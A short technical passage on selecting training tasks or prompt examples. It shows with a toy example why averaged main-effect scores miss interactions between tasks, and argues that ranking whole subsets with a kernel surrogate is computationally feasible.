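Given the derivation, any real gain here must come from better-estimated main effects or from different sampling. To use interactions, the method would have to score whole subsets. Suppose a target's performance is 1 if the training data include exactly one of tasks A and B, plus 0.2 if they include C, while D has no effect. With balanced sampling, the averaged scores are 0.7 for C and 0.6 for each of the others. Choosing two tasks by these scores means picking C and then guessing among A, B and D. Pairing C with A or B gives 1.2, but pairing it with D gives 0.2.

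An accurate kernel surrogate would predict these results for each pair, so ranking the pairs directly would avoid the mistake. The same search is feasible in the paper's experiments because there are 230,300 ways to choose four of 50 prompt examples and 84 ways to choose three of nine partner tasks, and each prediction takes only a few dozen similarity calculations.
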